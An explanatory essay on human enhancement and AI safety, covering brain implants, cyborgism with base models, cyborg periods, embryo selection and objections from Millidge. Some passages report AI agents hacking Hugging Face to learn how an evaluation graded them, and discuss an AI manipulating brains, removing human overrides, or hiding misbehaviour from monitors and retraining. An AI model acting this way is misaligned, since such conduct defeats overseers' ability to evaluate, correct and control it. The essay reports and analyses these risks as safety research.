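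Speech has improved quickly too. On 28 October Neuralink announced that a participant with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses people, had reached 75 words per minute in the first week, with errors in 5.8 per cent of words. 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the study's planned enrolment as about six people. Neuralink hasn't published a full paper on the result. *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* (roughly, "Musk, who lets ALS patients speak, is not yet number one") by 江流川 (2026) adds that the company hasn't said whether 75 was the average or the top speed, or whether the participant knew the sentences in advance. For comparison, the article reports that in 2023 a Stanford team reached 62 words per minute with 23.8 per cent errors, and a team at the University of California, San Francisco reached 78 words per minute.

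The strongest evidence that these implants are useful comes from the University of California, Davis. A man with ALS used its implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months and produced over 180,000 sentences. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, reports that he worked full time and didn't need researchers present. This is only one person, but 19 months of daily life is a much harder test than a successful first week.

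Paradromics, a rival of Neuralink, implanted its device in its first long-term participant in June (Paradromics 2026). By September she was choosing her own words and talking to her grandchildren by phone. In *Think Fast*, Paradromics claims a rate of more than 200 bits per second for the device. It measured this before anyone had the implant long term, so the figure is how much data the hardware can carry, not how fast a person can communicate with it.

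All of these implants are medical devices that restore some of what people lost to illness or injury. A healthy person who used the Neuralink speech implant instead of their voice would talk about half as fast. Users match or slightly beat healthy people only in cursor control, according to the company's own figures.

The risks also look very different to someone who has no lost function to restore. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) reviews reports of neurological complications, wound complications and device degradation. When a device stopped working, some participants also lost functions they had come to depend on. The patient groups were small and sometimes overlapped, long-term follow-up was incomplete, and Tu concluded that no type of implant should be considered generally safe yet.

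### Interfaces without surgery

eWeek's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Bets on Mind-Reading Tech* quotes Altman as saying he would "definitely not sew something to" his brain. He would like to think something and have ChatGPT respond, and says he may want the link to be "read-only".

Sam Altman is a co-founder of Merge Labs in a personal capacity. The company has raised $252 million from OpenAI and others, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*, and hopes to reach many more neurons than existing devices do. Another co-founder, Mikhail Shapiro, has worked on adding genes to cells so that the cells respond to ultrasound, a technique that could replace electrodes. OpenAI says in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) that AI will help interpret people's intentions from weak and noisy signals. It calls Merge Labs a research lab with a long-term mission and gives no date for a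 product.

Others are trying ultrasound without the genes. Constantin (2026), in *'The pieces are finally in place'*, reports that Bridge Neurotech raised $13.5 million in October to read the brain this way. Aleph, the startup behind *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026), has used ultrasound to map the blood vessels of a living person's brain through the skull. Active neurons draw more blood, so a series of such images could show which areas are busy. Aleph argues that implants see too little, since 1,000 electrodes cover at most 0.001 per cent of the brain. That estimate is generous. If each electrode recorded one neuron, the share would be about a millionth of one per cent. But blood flow takes a second or more to respond to neurons, which is a serious drawback in a device meant to speed people up.

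Subsense plans to send magnetically controlled nanoparticles through the nose into the brain, where they would read or stimulate neurons. It is still experimenting on mice, and the headset it displayed in September was a mock-up.

*Noninvasive decoding of typed sentences from human brain activity* (Levy, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of decoding text from brain activity without an implant. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 35 healthy volunteers typing sentences they had just memorised, and trained a neural network to reconstruct the text. Using measurements of the brain's magnetic fields, the network got 29 per cent of characters wrong on average, from 18 per cent for the best participant to 47 per cent for the worst. With scalp electrodes, which are much cheaper and more portable, it got 65 per cent wrong. Both error rates are far higher than that of the keyboard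 the volunteers were typing on, which is close to zero.

### Is bandwidth really the bottleneck?

English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information. At five characters per word, someone who types 120 words per minute sends 120 × 5 / 60 = 10 bits per second. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human behaviour in general conveys information at about this rate. The same calculation gives rough rates for other channels.

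| Channel | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| BrainGate typing implant, top speed | 22 | 1.8 |
| Neuralink speech implant, one participant | 75 | 6 |
| Fast typing | 120 | 10 |
| Ordinary speech | 150 | 12.5 |
| Silent reading | 240 | 20 |
| Language model writing 50 words a second | 3,000 | 250 |

Musk is right that the gap is large. The model in the last row writes 25 times as fast as the typist, and its owner can run thousands of copies.

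It is much less clear that a better link would close the gap. Fingers and mouths work very differently, yet both deliver around 10 bits per second, probably because the brain can't decide what to express much faster than that. Few people could dictate a good plan at 150 words per minute, even though they can talk that fast. If the brain is the limit, most of the capacity of a 1,000-bit-per-second link would go unused.

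Supporters can reply that Zheng and Meister's number describes behaviour, and that much brain activity never reaches behaviour. Paradromics has found distinct patterns for listening, preparing to speak, attempting to speak and imagining speech. A device that picked up several reactions at once could collect more than the person could ever type. This is a good reply for training an AI on brain data, but a weaker one for directing an AI, because people can't send an instruction before they've made up their minds.

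The gain also depends on how much of a job consists of passing information back and forth. If that takes a fraction *p* of the total time and a new link makes it *k* times as fast, the whole job goes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*) times as fast (Amdahl's law). If a researcher spends a fifth of the day typing and reading, even an infinitely fast link makes them only 1.25 times as fast. Someone who supervises AI all day might spend four-fifths of their time reading its output, so they could become at most five times as fast. But most of that time is spent understanding the text, which a faster link wouldn't speed up unless it also made the person think faster.

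niplav makes a related point about supervision. If an interface makes people twice as good at overseeing AI, the advantage disappears once the AI becomes twice as capable. Even a tenfold improvement is only 3.3 doublings. At the four-month doubling time on METR's earlier plot, AI would cancel it in about 13 months, although the length of tasks an AI can do is only a rough guide to how hard it is to supervise.

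Interfaces have improved much more slowly than AI. The best result in a 2017 Stanford study was 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science. Neuralink reported 10 in January, less than a threefold increase in about nine years. Musk has predicted that Neuralink will beat the old records by orders of magnitude. As niplav notes, researchers who build AI would presumably buy the same implants as those trying to make it safe. A large improvement could therefore speed up both kinds of work.

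### Objections to the merge

niplav found no clear account of how merging people with an AI would make the AI safe, and considers three ways it might work, each with a problem. First, an AI could show a person possible futures and aim for whichever ones their brain responds to best, but an AI that maximises a brain signal might find it easier to manipulate the brain than to improve the future. Second, people could take over one part of the AI's thinking, such as long-term planning. The combined system would then have to wait for its human part, and might be outcompeted by a system without one. Third, the person could override the AI's decisions, but this would give an AI with other aims a reason to remove the override.

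In the most plausible version, a person follows the AI's reasoning in real time and stops the AI when they see a bad plan forming. This could be useful, but it is still human supervision with a better view of the AI's reasoning, and it works only as long as the person understands what they see.

Musk's comparison with the layers of the brain doesn't help here, because a superintelligent third layer might have its own goals and plan better than the cortex, whereas the limbic system, as niplav points out, does not. After reviewing the arguments, niplav raised their estimate of this research's value for alignment by a factor of about 1.5, without much confidence in the number, but still thought other work more promising.

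Some supporters have something more drastic in mind than implants. Émile Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, quotes Altman as saying in 2016 that the "full-on-crazy version" was uploading people's brains to the cloud, and that he would love it. Whether an upload would still be the same person is a separate problem. Torres also asks who would own the computers that uploaded minds ran on, and predicts that the billionaires would keep everyone else out. That prediction is speculative, but the question of ownership also applies to ordinary implants, because people who can't do without a device depend on the company that updates and repairs it.

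If the link can write to the brain, niplav argues, limiting it to a few bits or one small region may not keep a hostile AI out, because the brain isn't divided into sealed compartments. One poster at The Brain and the Chip proposes hardware that keeps AI-controlled stimulation within safe limits. Such hardware can cap the electric current but can't check whether the resulting perception is accurate.

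Altman's read-only link would avoid this danger, because an AI couldn't use it to alter a person's neurons directly. The AI could still manipulate its user through a screen, and could learn a lot about how to do it from their brain data. But a read-only link wouldn't provide most of what Musk and Kurzweil hope for, because it can take instructions and help train an AI but can't add anything to a person's mind.

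Reading brain activity has dangers too. niplav cites a 2020 essay that treats brain interfaces as a possible cause of permanent global totalitarianism. People living under a dictatorship can usually keep their opinions to themselves, and a government that could read those opinions would be much harder to resist or overthrow. Current devices are far from able to do this. The implants need surgery and calibration with a willing user, and Levy and colleagues needed volunteers who would sit and type.

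The protection is weaker than it sounds, because it depends partly on what the decoders detect. People can refuse to attempt a movement, but they find it harder not to talk to themselves, and Paradromics is learning to recognise imagined speech. The "that's not what I meant" signal is useful to an AI because people produce it without deciding to. An employer or a police officer could use the same kind of signal to see how someone reacts to a slogan or a photograph.

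## The case for people working as one unit with language models

People can work closely with an AI without a link to the brain. In *Cyborgism* (2023), Nicholas Kees and the pseudonymous researcher janus proposed that alignment researchers learn to think with a language model through a keyboard and better software. The person would supply the aims, and the model would supply knowledge and many different ideas. They hoped that with enough practice, the person could steer the model as if it were part of their own mind. Philosophers call a similar idea the extended mind.

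Kees and janus expected humanity to eventually lose control of its future to powerful autonomous AI unless people coordinated to prevent it. They wanted to get as much useful thinking as possible out of language models before then, without making it happen sooner.

### Why they didn't want to build agents

OpenAI had recently published a plan to hand more and more alignment research to AI assistants, with humans mostly overseeing the work. Kees and janus objected that a good research assistant needs the same abilities that would make an AI dangerous.

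They preferred base models, which are trained only to predict how a text continues, not to behave as assistants. GPT-3, the OpenAI model janus knew best, drifted off topic and lost track of long documents. It didn't know the date unless someone wrote it in the prompt. After one mistake it was more likely to make another, because its output became part of the text it was continuing. These weaknesses kept it from pursuing a goal for long, so anyone who fixed them would be helping to build an autonomous agent.

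Timing was also a problem, because agents would be poor researchers until most of the weaknesses were gone, and by then an agent capable of taking over might be very close. Building an AI that only answers questions wouldn't avoid this, because to answer a hard question it would still have to split the question into parts, stay focused over many steps and know the relevant facts about the present.

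Kees and janus proposed keeping language models' weaknesses and using them. A model that drifts easily is easy to steer. A model that doesn't remember yesterday's failed approach can start afresh, which researchers find hard to do. Erratic output is useful if the user wants the best idea in a batch and can discard the rest. If one draft in 20 is good and the drafts vary independently, a batch of 20 has a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of containing a good one, and a batch of 100 has a 99 per cent chance.

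The person still has to recognise the good draft, so the method works best on problems where judging an idea is much easier than having it. Alignment may not be one of those problems. Kees and janus themselves wrote that alignment research "often lacks contact with reality".

Training a model to be an assistant also reduces the variety that the method depends on. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on Gwern's website, describes how such models start to sound the same and some refuse to write poems that don't rhyme. Janus used base models almost exclusively.

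### A session on Loom

Janus built a program called Loom to steer these models. It generates several continuations of a text, shows them together and saves them as branches of a tree. The user can follow any branch, edit it, or return to an earlier point and start another. By 2023, janus's largest tree had about 10,000 pages, and its longest branch had about 300.

OpenAI's base model code-davinci-002 wrote the essay *language ex machina* by this method, with janus steering. Janus began with only a heading, "Natural Language as Executable Code", and the symbol that opens a quotation. They were looking for ideas about language models that they had never seen in writing but felt sure were coherent.

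The model continued the text from there. In janus's usual procedure, the model writes between a few and over 100 continuations, and janus reads them and picks one. The next choice usually comes within a paragraph. Sometimes janus changes a word or writes the first half of a sentence. For this essay, janus kept only passages that made some kind of sense, partly because a bad passage would have made the following ones worse.

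The finished essay gives a fair account of how a language model works. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, draws one at random, adds it to the text and repeats. Much of the rest is invented. Janus warned readers that most of the links lead nowhere, and the essay credits a quotation to Richard Feynman, citing an appendix that his memoir doesn't have.

Janus was surprised at how much they could control the text by selecting continuations. Choosing one of five supplies log₂ 5, or 2.3, bits of information, and choosing one of 100 supplies 6.6. At one bit per character, a 100-word paragraph contains about 500 bits, so a person who makes one such choice per paragraph supplies roughly 1 per cent of the information and still decides the direction of the text. Ashby had wanted a machine to do the selecting because he thought it was the hard part, but on Loom the machine produces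 the possibilities and the person selects.

But that leaves the model a lot of room to influence the result. Before building Loom, janus used GPT-3 through a text game called AI Dungeon. During a fight scene, one character stopped to describe a "Loom of Time" that pruned the branches of a story. Janus started a new branch and nudged another character into asking about the device, and eventually an operating manual for it appeared in the text. Janus had been looking for a revelation about their problem, but hadn't chosen or expected a manual.

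Kees and janus defined a cyborg as a system in which "the human is the only one steering". This is hard to accept without qualification, given the story of the manual. One commenter on their post objected that nobody knows how to tell whether a person still controls a cyborg they are part of. In reply, someone agreed that the plan depended on an answer. Kees and janus had already listed a formal account of agency among the things they still needed.

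By janus's account, GPT-3 was too weak to be much direct help with alignment research. Janus had used it to draft posts and to criticise ideas through simulated conversations with researchers, but the main benefit was a better understanding of the models. In 2020, for example, janus wrote about getting models to reason step by step, a technique that most people in the field noticed only two years later. This is decent evidence that long practice teaches people how models behave, but we can infer little from one person's experience about how much faster a whole field would move.

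### How the plan could backfire

The authors worried most that the method would speed up AI research in general. They thought a tool for exploring ideas in prose would help alignment researchers more, because alignment work is wordy and philosophical, whereas people who make AI more powerful can often just try things and keep what works. They also proposed avoiding public demonstrations and tools that worked well without training, and keeping the most useful tools secret if necessary.

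They admitted this was the weakest part of their plan. Researchers who make AI more powerful would also benefit from thinking better, and the more a tool helped, the harder it would be to keep it from them. niplav's objection to brain implants, that both kinds of researcher would buy them, also applies here.

The tools could also turn into agents. Kees and janus compared this to improving a missile. A better shape and better aim help, but wind limits the accuracy of an unguided missile, so to do better the designer has to let it correct its own course. Each choice a person makes on Loom is an example of how to steer a model, and a company could train another model on those examples to do the steering itself. Kees and janus expected this to be a constant temptation, since it would save time and allow the work to expand.

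Or the method might not help much. One commenter pointed to Amdahl's law, which also limits the benefit of a faster brain link, and doubted that cyborgs would speed up research by even 50 per cent. For that, the model would have to do a third of the work instantly. The commenter therefore expected agents to win. Kees and janus said they would abandon any line of work that became too risky, but others could still continue it.

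*The Compleat Cybornaut* by ukc10014, Jozdien and Kees (2023) reports that researchers at two training programmes, AI Safety Camp and SERI MATS, were working on the idea that year.

### Cyborg periods

A partnership like this makes sense only while both partners contribute. *Cyborg Periods* (Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar, 2023) proposes that each field could pass through a human period, a cyborg period and then an AI period. In the human period, people clearly outperform AI. In the cyborg period, a person and an AI together outperform either one alone. In the AI period, the person's contribution is negligible or even harmful.

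A commenter suggested telling the periods apart by asking how best to spend $1,000 on a project.

| Period | Best use of the $1,000 | Examples from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Human | All on people | Alignment research, high-level decisions in organisations |
| Cyborg | Some on each, even if the price of either changed tenfold | Visual art, programming, trading |
| AI | All on AI, because moving a dollar to people would make the result worse | Chess, Go, shogi |

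Adding a person to an AI can be worse than using the AI alone, even if the AI can ignore the person's advice. Suppose that advice is much worse than the AI's in 999 cases out of 1,000, and nobody can reliably pick out the remaining one. Following the advice does harm, and ignoring it means paying for advice that isn't used.

Cyborg periods come at different times in different fields because the fields consist of different tasks. A cyborg period can begin once AI is good enough to improve some of the work, and it ends when people no longer improve any of it. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so people had little to add once engines were much stronger than human players. Running a company involves planning years ahead, negotiating and persuading people, and an AI could be excellent at one of these and poor at another, so a field like that could have a very long cyborg period. Kulveit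 and Hadshar thought that global supply chains had been in one for decades and that some fields might never leave theirs. Other fields could skip the period if AI went from being little help to being better than any team with a person in it.

The order of these changes could matter a great deal. If AI helps people coordinate before it automates AI research, they might agree on limits. If it first transforms how ideas spread, an ideology that treats handing power to AI as virtuous could become popular before any such agreement exists. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* similarly argues that early changes affect who has power and what tools are available when later ones arrive.

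Kulveit and Hadshar expected many of the most important decisions about AI to fall within cyborg periods, when people would have more power than before and better understand what they were dealing with. Because these periods might be short, they recommended practising early and gave cyborgism as a good example. They placed alignment research in the human period, so cyborgism was in effect a bet that alignment research could enter its cyborg period before AI research stopped needing people.

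### The laboratories built agents anyway

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a post marking the first anniversary of the book of the same name, dates the rise of AI agents to 2025. That year, products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex began automating software tasks that take a person hours. METR's time horizons have grown rapidly since then.

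These agents can do much that GPT-3 couldn't, including keeping to a goal over a long task. Someone who gives an agent a day's programming and comes back for the result is using what Kees and janus called a genie, an AI that carries out an order and waits for the next one. They considered a genie the opposite of a cyborg.

Their warning about agents looks more credible than it did in 2023. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents got access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, report that people in AI safety largely treated such incidents as a crisis for alignment. Kapoor and Narayanan look for a middle ground between that community and cybersecurity experts. The incident shows that agents can break rules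 in pursuit of a goal, but it is far from showing that they could take over.

The authors were less accurate about how useful agents would be before they became dangerous. Agents were automating hours of work in 2025, about a year before the hacking. In programming, the case for steering a model paragraph by paragraph is now much weaker, because a person who checks every branch slows down a model that can work alone all day. The case for steering is stronger when choosing what to research, since the models were still poor at designing new AI tests when METR tried them.

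### Pairs could become dangerous first

Most writing about cyborgs concerns the good they could do. *Cyborg Takeover* (Soundar and alkjash, 2026), a December post that its authors label "paranoid speculation", is about the harm. They argue that people closely integrated with AI will probably reach dangerous levels of ability before any AI does alone. Their opening example is a mathematician who had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude the month before.

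The claim about timing almost follows from the definition of a cyborg period. If a person working with an AI is better than the AI alone at something dangerous, such as hacking or mass persuasion, then as models improve, the pair will reach any given level of danger first. The argument fails only in fields that skip the cyborg period or have already left it. It also assumes that people with bad aims work with models as well as people with good aims do.

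Soundar and alkjash think that methods for making AI safe are insufficient here because they were designed for an AI acting alone. Aligning an AI to someone who wants to seize power only makes it more useful for that purpose. The human in a cyborg supplies the aims, so the pair can be dangerous even if the model has no dangerous aims of its own. Refusals help less than they would against an open request, because the person can hide the overall plan and ask only for parts that look harmless. A company that tests its model without a skilled partner could also underestimate what the two can do together.

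They also warn that a pause in AI research might not stop pairs from improving, because more people would adopt the existing models and interfaces would get better. Janus's early experience supports this. When they built an interface that displayed up to a dozen continuations at once, the results improved so much that they were almost convinced, wrongly, that somebody had upgraded the model. But a pause would still prevent the gains that come from better models, and a person working with a fixed model would presumably run out of easy improvements eventually.

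Human-AI pairs have weaknesses that make them easier to contain than an independent AI. A commenter on *Cyborgism* argued that a badly motivated cyborg is a more gradual problem, because the slow human part limits both the harm and the good it can do. Police can also arrest the human. These protections weaken as the person delegates more to the AI, although the danger then comes increasingly from the AI itself.

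In *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, the sociologist James Hughes (2026) sees the main danger in completely alien machine minds and the oligarchs building them. He considers the fear of a hostile, enhanced overclass a weak argument against improving humans gradually and democratically. He may be right about improvements that everyone can get, but his view is much less reassuring about an employee of an AI company who works every day with a model that nobody outside the company can use.

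## The case for making human minds smarter first

Kees and janus hoped that language models would help today's researchers solve alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, think the problem is too hard for those researchers. They want to stop AI development, make some people considerably smarter, and give those people years or decades to work on alignment.

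### Why smarter people might succeed

Yudkowsky and Soares make this case in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think alignment is solvable in principle. But *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, another page in the supplement, says it looks far beyond what today's researchers could solve "on the first critical try", meaning the first time an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone if its aims are wrong. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but nobody would survive a failure on that try.

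Researchers would therefore have to know that their solution worked before they relied on it. Yudkowsky and Soares think people are bad at this. Alchemists, for example, kept fooling themselves that they knew how to make gold. But Einstein worked out general relativity from slight evidence, long before satellite clocks could test it. People "one or two steps beyond Einstein" might notice their own rationalisations and reach the point where their ideas work whenever they expect them to.

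AI companies hope to have AI solve the problem instead. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve what the best humans can't is already smart enough to be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer. They say humans come "pre-aligned". The smartest people have the same basic social motives as everyone else, and other people have some chance of telling which of them are kind.

The hope about self-knowledge is the weakest part of the argument. Einstein spent his last three decades on a unified field theory that didn't work. The argument also depends on having only one critical try. If most flaws can be found and fixed in weaker AI systems, and those fixes carry over to stronger ones, there is much less need for a super-Einstein.

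In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former alignment researcher who now works on human intelligence amplification (HIA), starts with the "reversal test". If making people less smart would not reduce the risk of extinction from AI, and today's level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the best one, then making people smarter would probably reduce that risk. He adds that there would be less reason to gamble on superintelligence if millions of geniuses were already curing cancer and ageing, and that smarter AI researchers would see the danger in their own work sooner.

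His *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026) collects the arguments against his own position. Society's ways of regulating dangerous technology are adapted to people as they are, so a fast increase in human intelligence could damage those safeguards, which directly answers the reversal test. Extra brainpower might speed up AI research more than alignment research, because work on making AI more powerful is easier to divide among many people. Greater intelligence without wisdom could also be dangerous, like an adult's strength in a three-year-old.

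A commenter on that post pointed out that millions of people have an IQ above 145, and almost none of them are doing anything about the risk from AI. Benson-Tilsen replied that good strategic judgement probably requires high intelligence and other rare traits, so more intelligence would still help people with those other traits. That may be true, but the commenter's evidence is about existing people, and it counts against the idea that smarter AI researchers would see the danger and stop.

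### The conditions

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a group of enhanced people might try to seize power, but they expect the problem to be manageable if the people start out visibly altruistic, become smarter only slowly, and work in a well-designed institution with good incentives. They would raise people's intelligence only as far as solving alignment requires.

They also insist that AI development has to stop first. They write that making humans smarter than Einstein "is not a plan for how not to die in ...". Even if new medicine greatly enhanced some adults soon, they don't think those adults could design a safe superintelligence while racing companies building an unsafe one.

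These conditions suit adults much better than embryos. Nobody can select an embryo for demonstrated altruism, and a genome is fixed at conception, so enhancing people slowly would take several generations of small steps. The institution could instead wait for a large group of enhanced children to grow up and hire the kindest. The others would be free to work for anyone, including an AI company if the halt had ended. Benson-Tilsen assumes that everyone would have access to the technology, because restricting it would be unfair and impractical. Universal access would reduce the danger of a small ruling group, but it would also mean giving up control over who becomes smarter.

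### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection is the only genetic method that parents can buy today. In IVF, a clinic fertilises several eggs and transfers one of the resulting embryos to the womb. Thousands of genetic variants each have a tiny effect on intelligence, and a polygenic score adds up the effects of those an embryo carries. Parents can then choose the embryo with the highest score. On average, compared with choosing at random, they gain

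*gain = i × r × s*

Here *i* is the selection intensity, or how far the best embryo is above the batch average, in standard deviations. For ten embryos it is 1.54. The within-family correlation, *r*, measures how well the score predicts differences between siblings. It is usually lower than the correlation among strangers, because people with high scores also tend to grow up in families that help them do well. The spread of scores among siblings, converted to IQ points, is *s*. IQ has a population standard deviation of 15, and according to The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, siblings have half the population's genetic variance, so *s* is 15 / √2, or 10.6.

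*Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) tested a new score on pairs of siblings and found a correlation of about 0.45. At that accuracy, the expected gain from selecting the highest-scoring of ten embryos is about 7.3 IQ points (1.54 × 0.45 × 10.6).

That figure includes a correction for the noise in short intelligence tests. The uncorrected correlation in the larger of the study's two samples was 0.355, which gives 5.8 points. The Infinitesimal had estimated that any such score could achieve at most about 6 points, also without the correction. In *Embryo selection*, Gwern calculated a gain of about 3 points with the best score available in 2016 and a maximum of 9.

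The company behind the new score sells it and has kept part of its method secret, so outsiders can't check the result properly. The score also predicts less well for people without European ancestry. Among East Asian Americans its effect was 59 per cent as large, which would cut the gain to about 4 points.

Each additional embryo adds less to the IQ gain. Choosing from twenty would give 8.9 points and choosing from a thousand about 15, but The Infinitesimal calls even ten healthy embryos optimistic. When a person takes the same IQ test twice in a month, the two scores typically differ by 8 points. One round of selection could still matter if millions of parents did it, but it won't make the children of ordinary parents smarter than Einstein.

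Companies already sell embryo selection, including Nucleus, which screens embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and also offers predictions of intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that the company's model projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos. If that is the gap between the best and the worst, choosing the best would gain about 7 points over choosing at random, similar to the calculation above. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, a 2026 study of breast cancer scores, advises against using polygenic screening alone as a routine way to choose embryos, partly because nobody has established its long-term effects on children's health.

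### Repeated selection, editing and emulation

Repeated selection could produce much larger gains. A laboratory would take cells from the best embryos, turn them into eggs and sperm, combine those into new embryos and select again. Each round would produce new combinations of genes without anyone having to grow up in between. Scientists have made eggs and sperm from other cells in mice but not in humans.

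Benson-Tilsen (2024) estimates in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* that a related technique could raise an embryo's score by ten standard deviations within a few months, for very roughly $100,000. He assumes that about a third of this would carry over to intelligence, a gain of 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 IQ points. With the newer score's correlation of 0.45, the gain would be about 67 points. His target is seven standard deviations above average, an IQ of 205, which about one person in a trillion would reach naturally. Even a 67-point gain would leave the child of average parents well short of that. He also assumes that the effects of genetic variants keep adding up in the same way far beyond the range of people studied.

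The biggest obstacle is epigenetic. Chemical marks on DNA help determine which genes are active, and eggs and sperm need the right marks for an embryo to develop healthily. Nobody yet knows how to set these marks reliably in lab-grown cells.

Gene editing would write the desired variants directly into an embryo, but it would take a great many edits because each variant has such a small effect. Anomaly, of the embryo-testing company Herasight, says in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away". A founder working on the problem reports slow but significant progress in the discussion under *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*.

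Editing the brain cells of adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. But the editing tools are hard to deliver to the brain and can damage DNA, and many of the relevant genes act in childhood. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic estimate of the maximum gain is two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points.

Whole brain emulation would mean scanning a person's brain in detail and simulating it on a computer. The simulated person could think faster, and engineers could try out improvements. *Biological superintelligence* argues that emulations and other enhanced human brains would avoid the alignment problem entirely, provided someone built them before a powerful AI.

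Benson-Tilsen considers brain emulation the most dangerous route. Thinking depends on processes in neurons that take longer than about five seconds, and nobody knows much about them, so engineers would have to fill the gaps with whatever seemed to work. The older parts of the brain, which strongly influence what people want, are especially hard to model, so the result might think like a person but have different values. A partial success could also show AI companies how to build more powerful AI.

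### Would enhanced people stay aligned?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge rejects the whole strategy in a November 2025 essay. He imagines spending a trillion dollars on it, roughly what companies spend on AI data centres, which would produce ten million enhanced children a year if each cost $100,000. Everyone else would soon depend on these people's decisions, so they would have to be aligned with the rest of humanity. He thinks that is harder than aligning an AI, because humans are known to want power and status, clever sociopaths can plan elaborate betrayals, and power tends to corrupt people who began with good intentions.

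His first argument is that engineers know an AI's training data, its learning algorithm and what it was rewarded for, whereas nobody knows how the brain learns. Breeding for kindness would require detailed knowledge of how genes affect personality, and every experiment would take 20 years. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that nobody has to invent kindness, because people already have it and the enhanced researchers would have essentially the same kind of brain. This answer is good for people slightly smarter than Einstein, but much weaker for people with an IQ of 300, whom Millidge thinks the technology might eventually produce, because no such person has ever existed.

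Engineers can also monitor an AI without its knowledge, by reading its written reasoning or decoding its internal activations. A person would notice a brain scanner, and no scanner can reliably detect that someone is plotting. Being easier to monitor is an advantage for AI, but only if the reasoning engineers read determines what the AI does. People have long practice at judging each other's characters, but they often get it wrong, which is how fraudsters succeed.

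Developers also have more control over what an AI learns than anyone has over what a child learns. They choose its training data and can test it in simulated worlds, while children pick things up from everyone around them and often decide that their teachers are wrong. Developers can also pause an AI, return it to an earlier state, train copies in different ways, and adjust its weights when it misbehaves, and nobody can do these things to a brain. Millidge asks what a society would do if a tenth of a generation turned out to be brilliant sociopaths plotting to take over, and finds every option dystopian.

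Millidge acknowledges that retraining an AI until it stops misbehaving may only teach it to hide the problem. Being able to try again is valuable if what works on weaker AIs also works on one that could take over. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it will, and most of the disagreement is about this.

Millidge adds that developers need to align only one AI, which they can then copy, while every enhanced person would be different. But the copies would share any flaw the developers had missed. People who differ can catch and oppose each other, and a person who turns out badly can't copy themselves.

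Finally, he argues that human values come mainly from culture and language instead of biology, which is why language models already understand them well. Values have also changed so much that people from earlier centuries might consider modern society badly misaligned. He is probably right that biology doesn't guarantee good values. But enhanced children would grow up among humans and learn the same culture, so this argument doesn't favour AI. It is also possible to understand what people value without caring about it, as sociopaths do.

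Emulations complicate the comparison, because engineers could pause, copy and edit them much as they do AIs. That would answer many of Millidge's complaints about control, but an emulation that turned out badly could make a million copies of itself.

Millidge's case is strongest against a society that entrusts its future to millions of people far smarter than anyone alive. It is weaker against a research institute staffed by slightly enhanced people, though their intelligence and shared interests might still help them take power.

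### Is there enough time?

A commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification* estimates that an enhanced child born today would need 20 to 25 years to become an active researcher. Most of the proposed methods also need years of development before they can be used. The table allows a year for conception and pregnancy and assumes research starts at 20.

| Method | Technology ready | First children turn 20 |
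|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection with current scores | Now | 2047 |
| Much stronger genetic enhancement, with generous funding | 2031–2036 | 2052–2057 |
| The same on Millidge's industrial scale | 2040–2055 | 2061–2076 |

The middle row uses a guess from the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2* that $200 million to $1 billion might make the technology work within five or ten years. Millidge's estimate is longer partly because he wants artificial wombs, and as far as he knows nobody has raised even an animal in one from fertilisation to birth. A research institute could use ordinary pregnancies instead.

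Human-level AI will probably arrive well before these children grow up. Millidge calls even a ten-year forecast for it long. Benson-Tilsen addresses this problem in *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026). Reprogenetics is the genetic engineering of future children, and he uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean an AI that could improve itself and would probably take over soon afterwards. He concedes that reprogenetics is "almost totally useless" if AGI arrives within 15 years, but he thinks nobody should be very confident that it will. He thinks current models mostly copy skills from human examples and are still poor at forming new concepts.

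He also argues that enhancement is worth speeding up even if AGI will probably come first. Suppose AGI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year, and enhanced people would make the world safe once they were ready. The chance of getting through 40 years without AGI is 0.95⁴⁰, or 12.9 per cent, and for 50 years it is 7.7 per cent. Having enhanced people ready after 40 years instead of 50 therefore reduces the risk by about 5 percentage points. If AGI's chance of arriving is 10 per cent each year, the reduction is about 1 point.

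The arithmetic is right, and reducing extinction risk by even one percentage point matters a lot. But the same model gives an 87 per cent chance that AGI arrives within the 40 years, or more than 98 per cent at the higher rate. As a main plan for surviving AI, enhancement therefore makes sense only with a halt to AI development. The halt would have to last about 25 years even if the enhancement technology went well, and longer if the new researchers needed decades to solve alignment.

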